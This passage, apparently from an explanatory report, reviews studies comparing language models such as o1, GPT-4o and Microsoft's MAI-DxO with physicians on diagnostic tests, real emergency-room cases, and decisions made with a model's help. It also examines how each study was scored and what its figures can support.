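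Still, the altered version is closer to a doctor's situation, since the right disease may not be among those the doctor has thought of. If o1 behaves like the other two reasoning models, the results also suggest that GPT-4o's Medscape score depends more on the answer options than o1's does.

### Questions written as traps

A harder test uses questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote a set of 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, to provoke the Einstellung effect, a psychologist's term for sticking with a habitual solution when the problem needs a different one.

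One question describes a patient who was born without a brain and takes anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. A brain bleed is impossible, but it is the tempting answer because medical texts often connect anticoagulants with bleeding in the brain. Other questions give a laboratory value near the usual cutoff for treatment and then explain why the cutoff doesn't apply. In 53% of the questions, one option is to seek more information, so the test-taker also has to judge whether there is enough to act on.

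The questions need only knowledge that medical students learn early. Five physicians averaged 66%, while o1 averaged 48% over 15 runs. DeepSeek-R1 did best among the models, with 52%. In one question about a patient with amputated limbs, o1 proposed measuring blood pressure with a forehead cuff, which doesn't exist.

This reverses the Medscape result, and the human score here is for individual physicians rather than a majority vote. On 80 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians were right, so a majority vote like the Yonsei study's would have scored at least 80%, more than 30 points above o1.

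Five physicians are a small group, however, and Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to exploit a suspected weakness of models. A low score on them shows that the weakness exists, but not how often an ordinary patient would trigger it.

The physicians and the models also struggled with different questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed and, by subtraction, about 52% on the other 80, while the physicians scored 36% and 73%. On the Spanish exam, by contrast, the hardest questions were hard for both people and models. If people and models fail on different questions, each is more likely to catch the other's mistakes.

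Asking a model the same question again wouldn't reveal most of these errors. Kim and colleagues treated agreement between the 15 runs as a measure of confidence, so a model that gave the same answer in 14 of them counted as 93% confident. Even the best models were overconfident by this measure, because they often repeated a wrong answer.

### Do newer models still fall for them?

The published results for newer models don't settle this. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a collection of medical tests that includes mARC-QA, where the average score was 36.8%. That average is a poor guide to how the best models perform, because it includes models small enough to run on a laptop. The strongest models in the comparison, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also date from 2025. o1's 48% is not a sound measure of the state of the art in December 2026.

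Some evidence suggests that the weakness persisted after o1. *MedEinst* (2026), a newer test of the same effect, analyzes the errors of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a third reasoning model. Sometimes a model never mentioned the decisive finding. Sometimes it identified the finding but still chose the most likely disease without trying to rule it out. More advanced models such as GPT-5 made a subtler error, inventing a biological mechanism to make the contradictory finding fit the wrong diagnosis. The analysis doesn't show how common these errors are, and GPT-5 is more than a year old.

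Warner and colleagues also tested whether the order of the options matters. They ran most multiple-choice sets three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. On mARC-QA, Grok 4's best and worst runs were 11 percentage points apart with shuffling, but 2 points apart when the order stayed the same. The gaps were 5 and 3 points for GPT-5.1, and 5 and 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

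Jung and colleagues don't mention shuffling the options in their five runs, so we can't tell from those runs how sensitive GPT-4o and o1 were to the order. If the effect was as small as for GPT-5.1, it couldn't account for o1's 9.3-point lead. An effect as large as Grok 4's would be more worrying, but it could explain the lead only if it pushed o1 toward the right answers, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

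Adding a wrong option can also lower accuracy. Medbullets, a set of licensing-exam-style questions, comes in four-option and five-option versions. Warner and colleagues found that the extra option, together with the shuffling, sometimes reduced accuracy considerably, mostly in smaller models. Some of that drop occurs because the chance of a lucky guess falls from 25% to 20%.

### Early and late in the same case

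A patient's case becomes easier as test results come in. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-4o and o1, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model first gives a differential diagnosis, then chooses tests, then makes a final diagnosis and plans the treatment. It also answers some miscellaneous questions. At each step, it can still see everything from the earlier steps.

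The researchers ran every case three times with each model and collected 16,254 responses, which works out to 258 questions per run. They switched off optional reasoning settings and web search. Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key, one student per answer.

The models did well on the final diagnosis but poorly on the differential diagnosis, where the failure rate often exceeded 80%. That rate depends heavily on the scoring. The questions ask for every answer that applies, and a response failed unless it included all the correct options and no incorrect ones. A list with five of six plausible diseases therefore scored the same as a list with none.

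Suppose a question has ten possible diseases and a model makes the right decision about each one 85% of the time. If the decisions are independent, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). A final diagnosis usually needs only one correct choice, so the same model would score much higher on that type of question.

The study's other figures support this. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, depending on the model. In the regression, accuracy was 21 points lower on the differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis, which implies very roughly 75% on the differential and 95% on the final. Accuracy of 75% is compatible with failure rates above 80% only if the accuracy figure includes credit for partly correct lists.

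Rao and colleagues give the failure rates of individual models only in their supplement. In the main article, GPT-4o was in the lowest-scoring group, and the o1 models did better. GPT-4o was 12 points more accurate on final diagnoses than on choosing tests (95% confidence interval 4 to 19).

The ranking uses a new score called PrIME-LLM, which draws a model's accuracy in the five kinds of question as a five-sided shape and measures its area. With accuracies a to e in order around the shape, and a perfect model scoring 1, that is:

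score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

If all five accuracies are equal, the score is their square. The highest score, Grok 4's 0.78, therefore corresponds to about 88% accuracy, and the lowest, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 0.64, corresponds to 80%. Squaring seems to account for most of the wider spread in scores, which Rao and colleagues present as a sign that the score captures differences that plain accuracy misses. The two measures also rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98).

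The researchers conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate alone can't show this, because a list can fail either for being too short or for including one disease too many. No clinicians took the test, and Rao and colleagues state that they didn't design it to compare models with people. A doctor marked the same way might also fail most of the differential diagnosis questions.

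At the last step, the model also has more information than at the first, and it has to name one disease instead of a complete list. The researchers could have separated these two effects by asking for the single most likely diagnosis at the first step too. If accuracy on that question were already high, the missing test results would matter less than the way the list is scored.

Even so, the final step most closely matches Medscape's diagnosis questions, which usually come after the examination and test results. o1's 92.6% on those questions is about what one would expect from the high scores on final diagnoses in the MSD cases. It is much weaker evidence of what o1 would suggest at the start of a consultation.

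### When a new fact arrives

A script concordance test examines the step in between, when a doctor already has a hypothesis and learns something new. In a question based on the dengue case, the doctor might be considering dengue haemorrhagic fever and then learn that the woman had a different type of dengue several years ago. The doctor would choose whether this makes the diagnosis much less likely, less likely, neither, more likely or much more likely. In another question, the new information might be that she has five children, which should not change the answer.

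There is often no single right answer, so a panel of experienced doctors sets the answer key. Usually, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit and the others earn credit in proportion to their votes. If nine of fifteen experts choose "more likely" and three choose "much more likely", then "much more likely" earns a third of a point.

Perfect scores are therefore rare even among specialists. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave such a test to 155 people. Medical students averaged 52%, residents 71% and qualified radiation oncologists 77%.

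McCoy and colleagues used this format to test models in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. They collected 750 questions from ten sources. Nine of the sources were previously unreleased, so models are less likely to have memorized the answers than with Medscape. According to *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, they compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors).

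OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o here, although o1 was well ahead of GPT-4o on the Medscape questions. McCoy and colleagues found that reasoning models overused the strongest answers and often failed to recognize that a new fact should change nothing. PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 is a reasoning model too and had the best score. The preview also wasn't the full o1, which may have done better.

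The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and doctors. In the example with fifteen experts, a model that answers "much more likely" is right about the direction but loses two thirds of the point. Separate counts of answers that moved in the wrong direction and answers that only moved too far would be useful, because moving in the wrong direction is usually worse for a patient.

The models are also old by now. The study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models, of which GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%. By the final version, o3 had raised the top score by about four points, so the results describe the models of 2024 and early 2025 rather than a fixed limit on what models can do.

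### Finding the information

None of these tests requires a model to find the facts for itself. Warner and colleagues tested this skill with a simulated electronic health record, in which a model has to look up a patient's data and sometimes place an order. GLM 4.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, narrowly beat GPT-5.1.

GLM 4.7 completed 37 tasks that GPT-5.1 did not. In 25 of them, GPT-5.1 searched the wrong part of the record, and in another 7 it did not place a required order. A large Qwen model failed 70 tasks that a smaller Qwen model completed, and in 51 of those it made the more alarming error of referring to the wrong patient.

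A Medscape question can't reveal failures of this kind, because its text always concerns the right patient and includes the relevant results. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-5.1, because the testing software didn't carry the model's reasoning over from one step to the next. Warner and colleagues think this may explain part of its poor performance. Searching a record is also easier than interviewing a patient, since the facts are already written down somewhere.

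### Open-ended tests that models win

A model can still do better than doctors without answer options. In a 2026 study in *Science*, o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

NEJM Journal Watch describes a test of Google's AMIE, a language model system built for medical diagnosis, on more than 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AMIE received only the history of the patient's illness, while board-certified clinicians also received the test results. AMIE still included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses more often than unassisted clinicians did.

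That result suggests that models can compete with doctors without answer options or a complete case description. But AMIE had an advantage that a doctor in a clinic lacks, because somebody had already questioned the patient and written the history.

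## How do o1 and newer models compare with identified physicians?

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1 series with people known to be clinicians, a comparison the Yonsei study lacked. They ran six experiments. Five used written cases and took their human scores from earlier studies. In the sixth, o1 and two doctors diagnosed real patients from a Boston emergency room.

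The team first posted the work as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). By the time *Science* published it on 30 April 2026, they had dropped "superhuman" from the title and the abstract.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The researchers randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center within a two-week period and went on to a general medicine ward or the medical intensive care unit. The published results cover 76 of them. For each patient, the researchers copied text from the hospital's records at three points:

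- At triage, they took the nurse's notes, including the patient's age, main complaint, vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis.
- After the emergency doctor's assessment, they took the history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's written reasoning.
- On admission, they took the ward team's own history, examination, assessment and plan.

At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The physicians worked only from the text the models received and never met the patients.

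Two other internists, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, had read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the true diagnosis. They scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written it. A list counted as a success if it scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the right diagnosis or something very close. The patient counts in brackets follow from the published percentages.

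| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage notes | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's notes | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission notes | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

With only the triage notes, o1 succeeded with more patients than either physician did after seeing the laboratory results and imaging reports.

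Several doubts about the Medscape result don't apply to this study. The records are private, so o1 can't have memorized them. There were no answer options, and nobody had tidied the notes into a teaching case. Rodman, interviewed by Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, described the study as evidence that models' diagnostic performance isn't just an artifact of written vignettes.

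But the comparison included only 76 patients and two physicians. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages and none at the third. At triage, o1 led Physician 1 by 12 percentage points. If the two had diagnosed separate groups of 76 patients, the margin of error on that difference would be about 15 points. The actual margin is smaller because they diagnosed the same patients, but o1's 17-point lead over Physician 2 is clearly more reliable.

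The two physicians' results also differed a lot. With the emergency doctor's notes, o1 succeeded with 8 more patients than Physician 1, who succeeded with 7 more than Physician 2. On admission, the gap between the physicians (7 patients) was larger than the gap between o1 and the better one (2 patients). With a different pair of internists, o1's lead could have been considerably bigger or smaller.

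The triage result is also the best test of independent diagnosis, because the later notes contain other doctors' conclusions. An admission note usually states what the ward team thinks is wrong, so a reader could do well just by listing that diagnosis first. This probably explains partly why the gap narrows between triage and admission.

### Did the graders know which lists came from o1?

To hide the source of each list, the researchers put them all in the same format and used a language model to spell out abbreviations. An emergency physician compared 100 disguised lists with the originals and found one error.

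The graders then guessed whether a person or a model had written each list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, and Brodeur and colleagues concluded that the blinding had worked.

For the second grader, it did. The first grader guessed on only 16.4% of the lists, and the reported accuracy is 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, which is the most natural reading, about 93% of the guesses were right. This grader could evidently tell the source of roughly one list in seven from the list itself.

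This probably made little difference. It would bias the result only if that grader scored the recognizable lists more kindly or more harshly, and the two graders settled their disagreements by discussion. Their scoring was somewhat imprecise, since they initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. A disagreement between 4 and 5 wouldn't affect the percentages in the table, but one between 3 and 4 could.

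### Were internists the right doctors to test?

Comparing o1 with internists on emergency room cases is open to objection, because emergency physicians see patients at triage every day, while internists usually meet them later, when more is known. The objection is strongest at triage, where o1's lead over Physician 1 was largest.

That objection is weaker for the later notes. All the patients went on to general medicine or medical intensive care, so they had diseases that internists treat. An emergency physician might not have done much better at this task. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about how urgently a patient needs care, where to send them and what to do immediately, rather than the exact diagnosis. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

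The study also included no patients who went straight home, so it can't show how often o1 would suggest a serious disease in someone with a harmless complaint. Peter Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might put the right diagnosis first and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

News reports sometimes confused the two versions of o1. Fortune (2026) credited the emergency room result to o1-preview, but the researchers got that result with the full o1. They used o1-preview for the five experiments with written cases.

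### Published case conferences

The best known of those five used the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series in which an expert reasons through a difficult hospital case before the diagnosis is revealed. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on this series since the 1950s.

o1-preview received 143 cases from 2021 to 2024 and wrote a list of possible diagnoses for each. The list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases, and the first suggestion was correct in 52%. Brodeur and colleagues also report a figure of 97.9%, but this counts any list with a potentially helpful suggestion, which is a very generous standard.

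The earlier study of Google's AMIE system included physicians' answers for 101 of the cases. o1-preview did better than those physicians, both on its first suggestion and on its first ten. On 70 cases that an earlier team had used, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

The researchers also asked the model which test it would order next. Two physicians judged its plan correct in 87.5% of 136 cases, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. Brodeur's worry about harmful extra tests is hard to check against these figures, because the scale measured whether a plan would lead to the diagnosis and didn't penalize extra tests.

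Memorization could explain o1-preview's accuracy here, as with the Medscape cases. The model scored 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones. The difference wasn't significant (P = .59), but the percentages imply that only 34 cases came after the cutoff. The margin of error on the difference is about 16 points, so the data are compatible with a real drop of 20 points. The results on emergency patients are much better evidence against memorization.

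### Five management cases and some smaller tests

o1-preview's largest lead over physicians came from questions about what to do next. The researchers used five written cases based on real patients, with scoring rules that 25 physician experts had agreed on in an earlier study. In that study, 46 physicians had answered with the help of ordinary reference sources, such as internet searches and the medical reference UpToDate.

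o1-preview's median score was 89% and the physicians' was 34%. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, hardly better than physicians. After allowing for differences between cases, Brodeur and colleagues put o1-preview's lead over the physicians at 48 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 38 to 59.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. In the preprint, it ran from 32 to 66 points. For the final version, the researchers collected three answers per case from o1-preview. The repeated answers give a better estimate of how the model does on these five cases, but little information about how it would do on others.

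The grading may also have favored the model. Two internists scored o1-preview's answers for the new study, whereas the physicians' scores came from the old one. The scoring rules award points for specific items, and a model can write a long answer that covers more of them. A physician who types "start antibiotics and call surgery" may know the rest of the plan but gets no credit for it. Still, grading probably doesn't account for all 48 points.

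On the six unpublished cases from a 1994 study, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. The model's estimated lead was 20 points, but the interval ran from just below zero to 41, so chance can't be ruled out with so few cases.

Another test used 20 virtual patients from a teaching program. Physicians scored how well each answer documented its reasoning, on a 10-point scale. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, attending physicians on 28 of 80 and residents on 16 of 72. The scale mostly rewards writing out reasoning in full, which language models do easily. o1-preview didn't include a significantly larger share of dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses at triage than the physicians or GPT-4 did, and that measure matters more to patients.

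In the remaining experiment, clinicians and models estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The 553 practitioners were the study's largest human group, and 61 of them were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's.

Brodeur and colleagues point out that all six experiments used only text and that the cases came mainly from internal and emergency medicine. Rodman told Narang that models are very good at combining information a physician has gathered, but poor at other parts of the process, such as examining a patient and calling other people for information.

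### Paying for each piece of information

A Microsoft team tested one of those missing parts, deciding what information to ask for. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) converts 304 of the same journal's case conferences into a set of exercises, called SDBench, in which the doctor or model has to ask for every finding.

In this format, the dengue case might open with one sentence about a 45-year-old woman with bleeding gums and bruises. The player then has three kinds of move:

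1. Ask about the history or examination ("Has she had a fever?").
2. Order a specific test, such as a platelet count.
3. Commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model with access to the full case acts as the gatekeeper. It reveals a finding only if the player asks for it, and it refuses vague requests. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

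Each round of questions costs $300, the assumed price of a visit, and tests cost what a large US health system charged in 2023. At the end, another language model compares the diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the published diagnosis.

An AI judge could favor an AI system, especially since both ran on OpenAI's o3. To check for this, in-house physicians graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict. Bias in the judging therefore can't explain a large lead.

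Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. The second picks the tests that would best tell those diseases apart. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks for errors. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

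In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, the model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and misdiagnosed the patient, at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a targeted test, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

### The physicians in Microsoft's study

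For the preprint, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain played the same game through a text chat. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience across the group. They attempted the 56 most recent cases, at an average cost of $2,963, and were right 19.9% of the time. The most accurate physician was right 41% of the time.

The clinicians worked under poor conditions. They couldn't consult search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the original cases are online. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent 11.8 minutes on each, whereas specialists at a major hospital had originally discussed the cases at length.

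The 22 October 2026 version in *Science* partly addresses this. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Reference material therefore reduced MAI-DxO's lead from 61 percentage points to 47.

Using generalists to represent "doctors" is harder to defend. TechCrunch, a technology news site, objected that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams, as 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Nori and colleagues concede that generalists might refer these patients, and ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or a whole hospital team.

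The 21 physicians produced 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, or nearly 14 per case. Pooling the diagnoses for each case would have partly answered the question by showing how a group of generalists performs, and the result would have been more comparable to the majority answer in the Yonsei study.

The *Science* version added emergency cases that were more ordinary, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. These are useful because every patient in the preprint's cases had something seriously or unusually wrong, so the preprint couldn't measure false alarms or performance on everyday illness. MAI-DxO's 33-point lead is smaller than its lead on the rare cases but still far larger than o1's lead over the Boston internists.

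The two emergency results aren't directly comparable. In Boston, everyone received the same notes, while participants in Microsoft's study had to request information. The Boston internists could also list five diagnoses, while Microsoft's participants had to commit to one. Either difference could lower physicians' scores more than the model's.

### How much have models improved since o1?

Most of MAI-DxO's ability comes from the underlying model. In the preprint, o3 got 78.6% of the complex cases right without the panel and 81.9% with the standard panel, which wasn't a significant gain. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. The standard panel also cut o3's average cost from $7,850 to $4,735, and a cheaper configuration scored 79.9% for about $2,400 per case, less than the physicians spent.

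GPT-4o scored 49.3% without the panel, which was already higher than the best physician's score. In the *Science* version, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had the strongest results, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026).

The case conferences also allow a rough comparison between o1-preview and o3. o1-preview was given the whole case presentation, and its first suggestion was correct in 52% of cases. o3 had to gather the information itself before committing to a single diagnosis, and it was correct in 78.6%. o3 did better in the harder setting, but the 27-point gap isn't a precise measure of progress because the cases overlap only partly and the grading rules differ.

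In June 2026, *Nature* published studies of two newer systems, a later version of AMIE and MIRA, that go beyond diagnosis and help manage patients through to treatment decisions. Both performed at least as well as physicians, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル* (2026).

Doctors who want an AI model's opinion often use a product made for them instead of a general chatbot. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. The study used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from HealthBench, which scores free-text answers against physicians' criteria.

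| | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The general models did better, especially on the free-text answers. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded those answers and may have scored GPT-5 higher for its style. But Google's and Anthropic's models also beat both clinical tools by more than 12 points, so bias toward OpenAI's models can't fully explain the gap. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that the clinical tools may retrieve the wrong material, use it badly, or run on weaker models.

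No physicians took this test, so it doesn't show how the AI systems it ranks compare with doctors. It also dates from late 2025, and at least one of the products has changed a great deal since then.

### Do multiple-choice tests still separate the best models?

Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's new model, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026, the first perfect score on that test.

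Although the top scores are still below 100%, the differences between them have become too small to interpret. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) ran 15 configurations of current language models on all 1,273 MedQA test questions in October 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each with low and high reasoning effort. The scores ranged from 78.3% to 96.9%.

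The best configuration answered 1,233 questions correctly. GPT-5's earlier score of 95.84% corresponds to 1,220, so the gain after more than a year of progress is 13 questions, which could easily be due to chance. Scores still span 19 points, so the test can separate strong models from weak ones and could help in choosing a small, cheap model.

Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the questions as possibly referring to a picture that isn't in the text. If some of those can't be answered without the picture, a perfect score requires a few lucky guesses or memorized answers.

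SDBench still leaves models some room to improve at 83% accuracy, and its cost measure can distinguish two equally accurate models. Rao and colleagues' strict scoring of lists of possible diagnoses also leaves more room for improvement than scoring questions with one right answer.

### Is the lead over known physicians as large as on Medscape?

The studies mostly agree with the Yonsei study on whether models or physicians did better. The table includes the trap questions by Kim and colleagues, on which the result was reversed.

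| Test | Physicians | Their score | Model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients, triage notes | 2 internists | 50.0% and 55.3% | o1 | 67.1% |
| Emergency patients, admission notes | 2 internists | 69.7% and 78.9% | o1 | 81.6% |
| Management cases | 46, with references | 34% (median) | o1-preview | 89% (median) |
| Complex cases, step by step | Generalists, with references | 36% | MAI-DxO | 83% |
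| Emergency cases, step by step | Individual physicians | 47% | MAI-DxO | 80% |
| Questions written as traps | 5 physicians | 66% | o1 | 48% |

The script concordance tests are another exception. Like the trap questions, they test whether a model responds sensibly to details that should or shouldn't change its answer. Doctors may well still outperform o1 on these tests, though newer models could have closed the gap.

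The models' lead over physicians ranges from 3 points over the better internist on admission to 55 points on the management cases. It tends to be largest when a generalist works alone on a problem outside everyday practice. o1's 9.3-point lead on Medscape is near the bottom of that range, but the comparison was with a majority answer, and the largest possible lead was 15 points.

On Medscape, o1 made 62% fewer errors than the majority answer. With the emergency patients, it made 26% fewer than Physician 1 and 34% fewer than Physician 2 at triage, and 13% and 39% fewer on admission, even though individual physicians should be easier to beat than a crowd. The emergency study supports the claim that o1 can outperform doctors at naming a diagnosis from text, but o1's advantage, measured by errors, was considerably smaller with real patients' records than on Medscape.

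## Do doctors and patients decide better with a model's help?

Jung and colleagues conclude that models like o1 could be valuable tools for health professionals, but no clinician in their study used one. The models answered alone, as o1 did in the Boston emergency room study.

A high score on complete cases doesn't guarantee that a model will help patients or doctors. A patient may leave out a key symptom; the woman with dengue, for example, might not mention her fever. Even if the model lists the right disease among several possibilities, the patient may settle on one of the others. A doctor can judge the suggestions better, but may still dismiss a good one or give up a correct diagnosis because the model's explanation supports a wrong one.

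### Members of the public with a chatbot

In a randomized study of 1,298 British adults, people who used a language model did no better than people who looked things up in their usual way, and on one measure they did worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each participant up to two of ten written scenarios about everyday medical problems, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

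Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
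| People using their usual sources | at most about 48% | no significant difference from people using a model |

The 48% is an estimate. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, and applying that ratio to 34.5% gives about 48%.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they received the scenario directly. The drop of about 26 percentage points came from what people told the models or how the models understood it. People's final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did.

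In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

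Participants were poor at picking out the models' relevant suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Part of the gap between the models alone and the people using them may come from the scoring. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be correct. The scoring doesn't explain why the control group beat the people with models, since the same rule applied to both groups.

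The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have put in less effort than a worried patient would. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. Higher exam scores wouldn't be evidence of that, because Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 multiple-choice exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, didn't predict the human results well either. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

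### Physicians who could change their answers

Doctors benefited more from a model in an experiment with 46 physicians working in dermatology. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it relied on. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether each passage supported it, and could then change their own answer.

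Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The researchers didn't plant any of CORA's mistakes, and the physicians were never told which answers were wrong.

The published counts make it possible to separate the gain when CORA was right from the loss when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right afterwards |
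|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) |

The gain of 16 points and the loss of 18 are about the same size, and the physicians improved overall because CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions. With a less accurate system, the same behavior could have made their decisions worse overall. The physicians also did worse than CORA alone.

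No group took a second look at the questions without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. This seems to have mattered little, because in the 44 cases where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, the physician never went on to find the right one.

The quoted passages seem to have made CORA more persuasive whether or not it was right. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought at least one passage supported CORA kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 for those who saw no support. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to CORA's answer in 77% of cases if they saw support and 34% if they didn't.

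Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage about the right disease can make a wrong answer look well founded. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary the passages at random, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to rate its sources as supportive. The sample is also small, with only 48 cases in which a physician was right and CORA was wrong.

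### How many of the model's mistakes must a doctor catch?

A doctor working with a model can correct its mistakes but can also change its right answers to wrong ones. The Medscape scores can illustrate the balance between these effects if we treat 85.0% as one doctor's accuracy, although it is actually the accuracy of a majority vote. We also assume that the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's, that the doctor never changes an answer when the two agree, and that the pair's final answer is right only if at least one of them was right alone.

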